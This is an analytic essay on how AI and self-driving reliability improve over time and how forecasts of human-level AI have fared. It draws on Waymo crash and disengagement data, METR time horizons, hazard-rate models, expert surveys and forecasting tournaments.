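The rule explains how an impressive demonstration can come many years before a product. Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early self-driving car from Waymo, now the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close to ready. Suppose such a car completes 90% of its 10-mile trips, and so fails once every 100 miles. In the interview, Patel put human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles. Closing that 4,000-fold gap requires 3.6 more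 nines of reliability, or 12 halvings of the failure rate. At the pace Karpathy remembered, that would have taken six to nine years.

In 2025 Karpathy still did not think self-driving was nearly finished, because he would count it as finished only when people no longer need a driving licence. He also suspected that remote staff help driverless cars more than passengers realise, although he stressed that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo. Crash statistics leave out any failure that a remote worker resolves before it causes a crash.

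Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of the decade on basic perception, which newer AI models provide with little extra work. Karpathy only partly agreed. If Patel is right, systems in other fields will start with a lower failure rate or need less work for each nine of reliability, but each nine could still take as much work as the one before.

### Interventions by safety drivers

No company has published how much work each nine of reliability took, so driving data can only show whether the failure rate halves steadily from year to year. The longest series comes from California, where companies with testing permits must report disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) describes these as incidents in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concerns.

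Waymo had 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 and 0.20 in 2016, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. The next two values come from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), and the 2025 value comes from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

| Year | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Halving time since the previous row |
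|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | – |
| 2016 | 5,000 | 6 months |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 6.1 years |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 1.0 year |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 8.7 years |

Over the ten years, the disengagement rate halved every 2.5 years on average, but the pace varied far too much to call the halving steady. WonderHowTo calculated that three more years of fourfold annual improvement would bring the rate to one disengagement every 330,000 miles, but called this highly speculative. Six years after the projected date, Waymo reported about one-seventeenth of that distance per disengagement.

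The slowdown may come partly from how companies collect the data. Robohub calls disengagements a "messy" statistic because teams report different things. The reports also cover only vehicles with testing permits. Waymo's test cars drove 3.3 million miles in California in the latest reporting year, whereas its driverless taxis drove about 15 million miles in the San Francisco area in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If Waymo moves its best-understood routes into the taxi service and uses test cars for new software and difficult places, the disengagement rate can stay high while the taxis improve.

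Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Consumer Watchdog lists 60,682 miles per disengagement for Zoox in 2025, three times Waymo's figure, and 646 for Nuro. The measure also has no human baseline, since human drivers have no automatic system to disengage.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the average time between disengagements of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software doubled about every 20 months. The failure rate per hour therefore halved every 20 months, and at that pace adding a nine of reliability would take about 5.5 years. Karpathy remembered gaining two or three nines in about that time, though perhaps for different years and a different measure of failure. METR used distances between disengagements that Tesla owners reported through surveys and tracking apps, and converted them to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities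 and 60 on highways. It warns that owners may use the software only where they expect it to work, which would bias the data.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers and are closer to what passengers care about. Waymo publishes such a comparison for its driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

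| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Halvings below the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 2.5 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 2.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 4 |

By these figures, Waymo's cars have passed human level, so there is no gap left to halve, though their crash rate could still be halving steadily.

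The size of Waymo's lead over human drivers depends on the human baseline. Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 1.9 halvings below it. The baseline also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

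Location matters even more. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 and the human rate is 6.71, about a 10-fold difference, or one nine. In Los Angeles, the rates are 0.86 and 2.49, about a 2.9-fold difference, or 1.5 halvings. Waymo's rate varies little between the two cities, so its lead depends mainly on how often human drivers crash in each.

Comparing successive reports can show whether the rate is still falling. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* covers the data available in 2024, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* covers data up to mid-2025. The December figures come from a Waymo announcement, and those for March and June 2026 come from two versions of Waymo's data page. Each figure is a cumulative average over all of Waymo's driverless miles up to that point.

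| Data through | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, share of human rate | Airbag crashes, share of human rate | Serious crashes, share of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 million | 27% | 16% | – |
| Mid-2025 | Nearly 100 million | 20% | – | 9% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 18% | 17% | 8% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | – | 18% | 6% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 18% | 18% | 5% |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), in October 2024 the company began to count injuries of unknown severity and adjusted the human baseline to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It later added more cities.

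Waymo's injury-crash rate has recently shown no sign of halving. Between December 2025 and June 2026, its cars drove another 100 million miles, and their cumulative rate stayed at 18% of the human rate. Allowing for rounding and assuming a stable human baseline, the rate on the new miles was between 17% and 19%. If it had been half the earlier average, the cumulative rate would have dropped to about 15%.

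The airbag figures also look flat, but a worked example on Waymo's site uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which is 29% of the human rate and well above every airbag figure in the table.

Waymo's serious crashes are too rare to measure a trend, though they seem to have fallen from 9% to 5% of the human rate in about a year. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 serious crashes through June 2026, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three crashes, the true rate could be from about 1% to 15% of the human rate, a range of almost four halvings. Some recent serious crashes may also be missing, because Waymo classifies crashes by their police reports, which take time to arrive.

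Waymo's cars avoid some types of injury crash much better than others. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 4.8 halvings. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of less than one halving, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. If many of them involve another driver running into a Waymo car, better software can prevent only some of them, and the total will approach an error floor.

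### A half-life for AI agents

For long computer tasks, the best-known series is METR's time horizon. METR tests AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Its current collection has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR sets the length of each of those tasks at the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of success against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

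The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task an agent can handle, not how long it can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a later comparison of different fields, METR noted that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

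A longer horizon does not directly tell a user how often an agent fails on a task of fixed length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple link. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute that a person would need for the task. Engineers call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. With L for the length of the task and H for the 50% horizon:

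success = 2^(−L/H)

One reason to expect this is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the agent has to succeed at all of them. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, for instance, has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The failure rate is 1 − 2^(−L/H). If the task is much shorter than the horizon, this is approximately

failure ≈ 0.69 × L/H

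so each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate. The next table applies the exact formula to a one-hour task.

| 50% horizon | Failure rate on a one-hour task | Reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | – |
| 2 hours | 29% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 16% | 46% |
| 8 hours | 8.3% | 48% |
| 16 hours | 4.2% | 49% |

Each additional nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. That is about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 13 months if it doubles every four. Ord stated the same result for a seven-month doubling time, with agents reaching 90% reliability on tasks of a given length about two years after they reach 50%, and 99% about four years after they reach 50%.

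### The test at 80% reliability

Ord's model has no adjustable parameter apart from the horizon, so METR's 80% horizons provide a direct test. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be log2(1/0.8), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is 25% as long. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the measurements.

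Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from Anthropic, fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon.

METR's own logistic curve, introduced in the first section, can accommodate such a gap. Written with the horizon H, it is

odds of failure = (L/H)^β

The exponent β here equals the first section's β divided by ln 2. At 80% success the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. For Claude Opus 4.5, this gives

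(27/289)^β = 1/4

and therefore β = ln(4)/ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58. Each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure by 2^0.58, or 1.5, so the odds halve only once every 1.7 doublings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons give a β of 1.0, which means its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The average slope METR reports for its tasks corresponds to a β of 0.87.

The two Claude models show why the slope matters. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost five times as long as the other's. If both had followed Ord's model, the failure rate on a 15-minute task would have fallen from 16% to 3.5%. On METR's fitted curves, it fell only from 20% to 15%. Most of the improvement was on longer tasks, so anyone who inferred reliability on short tasks from the 50% horizon would have greatly overestimated the progress.

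### Agents that fail early

Gus Hamilton tested Ord's assumption with a more flexible model. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying when machines break down or patients die. It adds one parameter, k:

success = 2^(−(L/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is above 1, the risk of failure per minute rises during the task, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

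Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for human experts. Larger models had a lower risk of failure throughout the task, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton cautions that he had limited data for estimating two related parameters, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

The result persuaded Ord that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). His earlier model had underestimated success rates on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and overestimated them on shorter ones. He remained puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, because a k of about 0.48 would reproduce its two horizons, but Hamilton's fit to the individual tasks gave it roughly the same k as other agents.

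For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate in Hamilton's model is approximately 0.69 × (L/H)^k, so it halves every 1/k doublings of the horizon. The next table compares the models on these tasks.

| Model | 80% horizon as share of 50% horizon | Doublings per halving of failures | Time per nine, 7-month doubling | Time per nine, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 32% | 1.0 | 23 months | 13 months |
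| Logistic, β = 0.87 (METR's average) | 20% | 1.2 | 27 months | 15 months |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | 15% | 1.7 | 39 months | 22 months |
| Logistic, β = 0.58 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 9% | 1.7 | 40 months | 23 months |

All of these models predict that failures on short tasks will halve steadily if the horizon doubles steadily and β or k stays constant, but they predict different halving times. Some evidence suggests that the shape of the curve has been stable. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212, and Ord notes that k changed little as models improved. The comparison between the two Claude models is evidence against a stable shape, but estimates for single models are noisy.

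### Random mistakes or impossible tasks

The hazard rate can fall without agents becoming more careful as they work, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so those still running are mostly on easier tasks. The average risk then falls even if the risk within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. The mixture of easy and hard errors in the previous section slows the decline in total error in the same way.

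METR's repeated runs suggest that success depends heavily on the particular task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of the six runs per task had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded every time on only 1.6% of the tasks and failed every time on another 1.6%.

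Users need to know whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. A 10% failure rate can mean that the agent fails one run in ten on every task, so a second attempt will usually succeed. It can also mean that the agent always fails on a tenth of the tasks, so retrying doesn't help. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% requires fewer random errors in the first case and new abilities in the second.

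People also depart from a constant hazard rate, and more strongly than agents. In METR's data, human experts succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. At a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have dropped to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would produce a slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard rate. If a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, the person, with a lower k, does better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

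Agents can also recover from mistakes if they can detect them. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes software projects in which agents write their own tests and revise the program until it passes, so a single bad decision rarely ruins the project. The researcher estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026, around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. These are one person's estimates, based partly on private experiments.

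The researcher expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. With a constant hazard rate, the 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were one working year of 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon two working days, the ratio would be 1 to 125. Recovery from errors can thus make very long tasks possible without much lengthening the tasks AI can complete with high reliability.

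### Why nobody has measured the 99% horizon

METR's current tasks provide little information at either end of the curve, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in May 2026, so the horizons of the strongest models no longer reliably show whether the doubling time is constant. METR (2026) also re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, with results mostly within the earlier margins of error, and corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March.

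The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they grew at similar rates. The length of a video hardly affected success in answering questions about it, so a horizon would have meant little for that task.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human completion times are hard to measure. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but this is an extrapolation.

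The statistical models give very different estimates in that range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the constant-hazard model uses the 50% horizon to estimate a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's logistic curve gives 7 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives 2 or 3 seconds. The logistic and Weibull curves both match the two measured horizons, so those measurements can't be used to choose between them. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well across the language models he tested, with each fitting better for seven of them. He estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

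## Forecasts built on the remaining distance

Some forecasters predict when AI will reach human level by estimating how much of the distance researchers have covered in a known number of years, then calculating how long the rest will take at the same pace. The result depends on whether "the same pace" means covering the same distance each year or the same fraction of what remains. They have based these estimates on experts' impressions and on benchmark scores, and many of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

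### Twenty years of progress in experts' memories

Robin Hanson, an economist, worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probabilistic methods in AI and wondered how far the field had come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his own area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance that had separated it from human-level ability 20 years earlier. A few colleagues with 20 years' experience roughly agreed, and none had noticed any acceleration.

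Over the next five years Hanson asked experts in other areas the same question, mostly when he met them at conferences. He asked them to judge each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick out areas that happened to do well. The table lists some of their answers.

| Expert | Area | Year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
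| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | None noticed |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None noticed |
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 2013 | 20% | – |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | 2013 | Less than 1% | – |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | Less than 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 2015 | 10% | Slower |
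| Henry Kautz | Language processing | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |

Hanson concluded that if 5% to 10% was typical, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

The experts had no common end point. Rossi thought constraint reasoning had covered a tenth of the distance, while Boi Faltings and Kautz said that in constraint satisfaction, a closely related field, machines had reached or passed human level 20 years before. Cardie's and Kautz's estimates for language differed by a factor of two. Each expert had to imagine a scale for the distance and a human baseline, so the percentages are much less precise than a benchmark score.

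### Constant speed and constant fraction

Hanson's calculation assumes constant speed. If a field covers a share f of the distance in T years, the time left is

T × (1 − f) / f

At a constant fraction, the same answer gives a halving time instead:

h = T × ln(2) / (−ln(1 − f))

The next table applies both formulas over 20 years. Steady halving never closes the distance completely, so the last column gives the time needed to close 95% of the original distance.

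| Covered in 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Halving time | Years until 95% covered, steady halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 62 years | About 250 |
| 10% | 180 | 132 years | About 550 |
| 5% | 380 | 270 years | About 1,150 |
| 1% | 1,980 | 1,379 years | About 5,900 |

Steady halving would thus have lengthened Hanson's forecast from centuries to nearly a millennium. The experts' answers could not show whether constant speed or steady halving was the better assumption, since the two hardly differ at first. If a field covers 10% of the distance in its first 20 years, it will have covered 20% after 40 years at constant speed, and 19% if it closes a constant fraction of the remaining distance.

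### A larger survey in 2016

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016. Each researcher named their subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how far it had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance between its state when they started and roughly human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates each answer at a constant rate and reports the median times remaining, counted from 2020.

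| Respondents | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|
| All 107 in the 2016 survey | 36 |
| Less than 10 years in their field (69 people) | 24 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
| At least 20 years (8 people) | 142 |
| Hanson's experts | 372 |

A single answer of 5%, given in 2012, would produce the figure of 372 years. At that rate the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020, leaving 372.

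It also assumes centuries of growth in computing. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a doubling every 18 months from 1952 to 2010. At that pace, the computing used by AI systems would have grown about 10,000-fold during the 20 years that the experts were judging. Another 372 years would multiply it by about 10^75, far more than anyone could ever build. Either systems reach human level long before then, or the growth stops and the old rate of progress no longer applies.

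Many respondents rejected the assumption of constant speed. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. AI Impacts counted answers on this point from nine experts in Hanson's survey, and four of them also reported acceleration. Acceleration could explain much of the difference between newcomers and veterans. If a field covers 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 5% in the next five, two researchers can agree about this history and still make different forecasts. Someone who saw all 20 years will calculate that 180 years remain, while a colleague who arrived for the last five will calculate 90.

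The same comparison can test steady halving, and the answers don't fit it. If the distance halves every 20 years, a researcher who has spent 5 years in the field has seen 16% of it disappear and, assuming constant speed, expects the rest to take 26 years. A researcher with 20 years' experience has seen half of it disappear and expects the rest to take 20. Veterans' answers should therefore imply earlier dates than newcomers' answers, but AI Impacts found that they implied much later ones. The evidence is weak because only eight respondents had 20 years' experience, people worked in different subfields, and newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Still, the researchers described a distance that was closing faster and faster, which is inconsistent with steady halving.

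AI Impacts also asked the researchers directly when machines would match people. The median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056, the same year the fractions implied. Other ways of asking about dates gave less consistent answers, which makes this agreement less impressive. The forecast can't be checked yet, but the experts' estimates for particular fields can be compared with what systems do now.

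### Language and analogy in 2026

The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw in 2012 was a program that described short, simple videos in a sentence. Human judges accepted 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem.

Cardie's estimate of 20% in 20 years implies that by 2026 language processing would have covered 33% of the distance to human-level performance at a constant speed, or 31% if it closed a constant fraction of the remaining distance each year. Kautz's 10% implies about 15% on either assumption. Nobody has measured the distance for the whole field, and translation models still fail most of the deliberately difficult examples in the *Last Translation Benchmark*. But the judges at WMT25 rated the best machine translations above professional ones for nine of 15 language pairs, and language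 models now answer questions, summarise documents and write programs. Both implied figures therefore seem too low, Kautz's especially.

For analogical reasoning, Mitchell's 5% implies only 8% or 9% by 2026. The visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 test a related skill, and by September 2026 the best system was within 5 points of a perfect score. The puzzles cover a narrow kind of analogy, so a high score does not mean the field is nearly finished. Still, a forecaster using Mitchell's rate would have expected far less progress.

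Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, offers an explanation for such errors in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but badly for tasks it cannot do at all. His example is a list of what AI could and couldn't do, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The list includes none of the abilities that seemed most important in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Someone who measured progress on the listed tasks would have had no data on those abilities.

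For tasks still beyond AI, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows how much computing and data are enough. By his estimate, AI developers already have as much of both as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, at least for most tasks, and lack only an equally good learning algorithm. He treats the computing needed to find one as equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between what researchers have used so far and the most that evolution could have used. This gives about a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by 2030, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. The method avoids extrapolating scores, but its result depends on a range that spans 15 to 19 powers of ten. Erdil thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10%.

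### Benchmark scores plotted against computing

When OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it published benchmark results for eight versions of different sizes. Lukas Finnveden used them to predict how larger models would perform. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, first put the benchmarks on a common scale that runs from chance to the best achievable score:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

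On a test with four answer choices, for example, guessing gives 25%. If the maximum is 95%, a model that scores 60% has covered half the distance. Finnveden had to guess the maximum for many benchmarks. Where he knew the human score, he set the maximum about 5% higher, and for translation he somewhat arbitrarily chose a BLEU score of 55.

He then plotted the normalised scores against the logarithm of each model's loss and used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to convert the loss into an amount of computing. He therefore forecast how much computing a given score requires, not when a model will reach it.

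Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He expected most of the straight lines to reach scores above 90% too early, because progress would probably slow before scores got that high. He preferred the S-curves, although he thought their predictions were more likely to be too low than too high. In the upper part of an S-curve, the remaining error follows a power law in computing power, so it again halves steadily if computing power grows exponentially.

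His curves separate slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a straight line starts at a normalised score of 50% and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in computing. After a hundredfold increase, the line is at 70%, and an S-curve with the same starting point and initial slope is at 69%. After a 10,000-fold increase, the line is at 90% and the S-curve at 83%. One more tenfold increase brings the line to a perfect score and the S-curve to 88%.

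Finnveden first checked the forecasts in 2022 against Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that used about eight times as much computing as GPT-3. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* compares PaLM's results with S-curves fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average score was right on the curve, and its scores for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were also on theirs. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and below the curves for factual questions, sentence completion and working out what pronouns refer to.

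Finnveden did not consider this a clear success. Two years of better algorithms should have raised PaLM above the curve, so a result on the curve was arguably disappointing. He also called the weighting of the benchmarks arbitrary and admitted he had never had a strong reason for choosing S-curves. Newer research had also found a more efficient way to divide computing power between model size and training data, which made his formulas outdated.

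In a third post, Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4's average was again on the curve, with one result above expectations, one about as expected and two below. The S-curves predicted average performance well, but single benchmarks less well. Straight lines would have given almost the same predictions over this range, so the checks did not establish that S-curves were better.

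### Back-tests with known results

A back-test checks a forecasting method without waiting for new models. The forecaster hides the results of the most advanced models, fits a curve to the rest and compares the curve's predictions with the hidden results. Epoch AI did this with 36 language models of 11 designs, whose compute spanned five orders of magnitude.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports an average error of 6 percentage points when an S-curve is used to predict overall performance after a tenfold increase in computing. The error grew gradually with longer extrapolations. Single tasks were harder to predict, with errors below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The method also needed some initial progress to extrapolate from, because near-zero scores are little indication of whether a steep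 rise is coming.

An average error of 6 points is too large to test steady halving near a perfect score. A forecast of 50% when the true score is 56% misses by less than a fifth of a halving, but a forecast of 90% when the true score is 96% misses by 1.3 halvings.

Epoch AI also used the curves to predict that models would pass the human score of 80% on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at about 6 × 10^25 operations of training. It gave a probability of about 90% that they would pass it by 5 × 10^26 operations. If computing grows fivefold a year, it would take about 16 months to go from the first amount to the second, which is much less than the disagreement between Hanson's experts and the younger researchers in the 2016 survey.

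### Experts who expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 on risks to humanity. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

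| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Better language models improve all four results, so the four results count for less than four separate surprises would. The participants also overestimated how quickly hydrogen from renewable electricity would become cheap and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

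Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. The questions covered nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, so the result does not prove that extending trends predicts benchmark results better than experts do.

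The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how much.

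In spring 2026, the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% success, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

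The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR had measured since 2019. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert expected growth to slow markedly after 2026, with the horizon reaching eight hours only by 2030. At a seven-month doubling time, it would grow from 3.4 hours to eight in about nine months.

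### Forecasts that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest ran for 2025. The 421 participants were mostly early-career people with AI experience, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the participants' median forecasts with the results. The table uses the best scores known once OpenAI had announced its o3 model in December 2024. Its last two columns convert the scores into halvings of the distance to 100%.

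| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Halvings forecast | Halvings achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Participants also predicted a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 represents human expert performance. The best measured score rose from 0.61 to 1.13, very close to the forecast and above the human baseline.

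SWE-bench Verified was the exception to the forecasters' usual pessimism. Some argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve, but the best score was already above 70%, where an S-curve flattens. The forecast also exceeded 87%, the share of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's own tests. If faulty test cases make some of the other problems impossible, the forecasters overestimated the remaining distance. Epoch AI doubted that such faults explained the result.

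The number of halvings in the same year ranged from 0.4 to 1.9 across the four benchmarks. No single halving time, not even one based on the actual average, would have predicted progress on all four.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compares his own forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He recalls predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his figures, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. But his forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 still seemed on track.

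Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

His second reason also shows the problem with applying steady halving to low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, the distance to 100% shrinks from 98 to 96 points, which gives a halving time of 34 years. If the score instead follows a logistic curve, the odds of success roughly double each year, and the score passes 50% less than five years later. Both forecasts use the same two measurements and assume a constant proportional rate of change, but the first applies it to the distance and the second to the odds.

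### When the skill being forecast is forecasting

Some forecasts of human parity concern forecasting itself. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the platform's selected professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus also runs tournaments in which developers enter forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists how a team of these programs scored against the professionals, with zero meaning that the team and the professionals did equally well.

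| Tournament | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap first widened, then shrank by the equivalent of four halvings in about a year. A forecaster who extended the trend in mid-2025 would have concluded that programs were falling behind. Between spring and summer 2026 the measured gap shrank by another 2.3 halvings, but both that change and the professionals' remaining lead could easily be due to chance. Once a gap to human level is this small, its halving time means little. The tournament results suggest that the projection for mid-2027 may be too late, although Metaculus based it on separate tests that gave all models a standard set of instructions.

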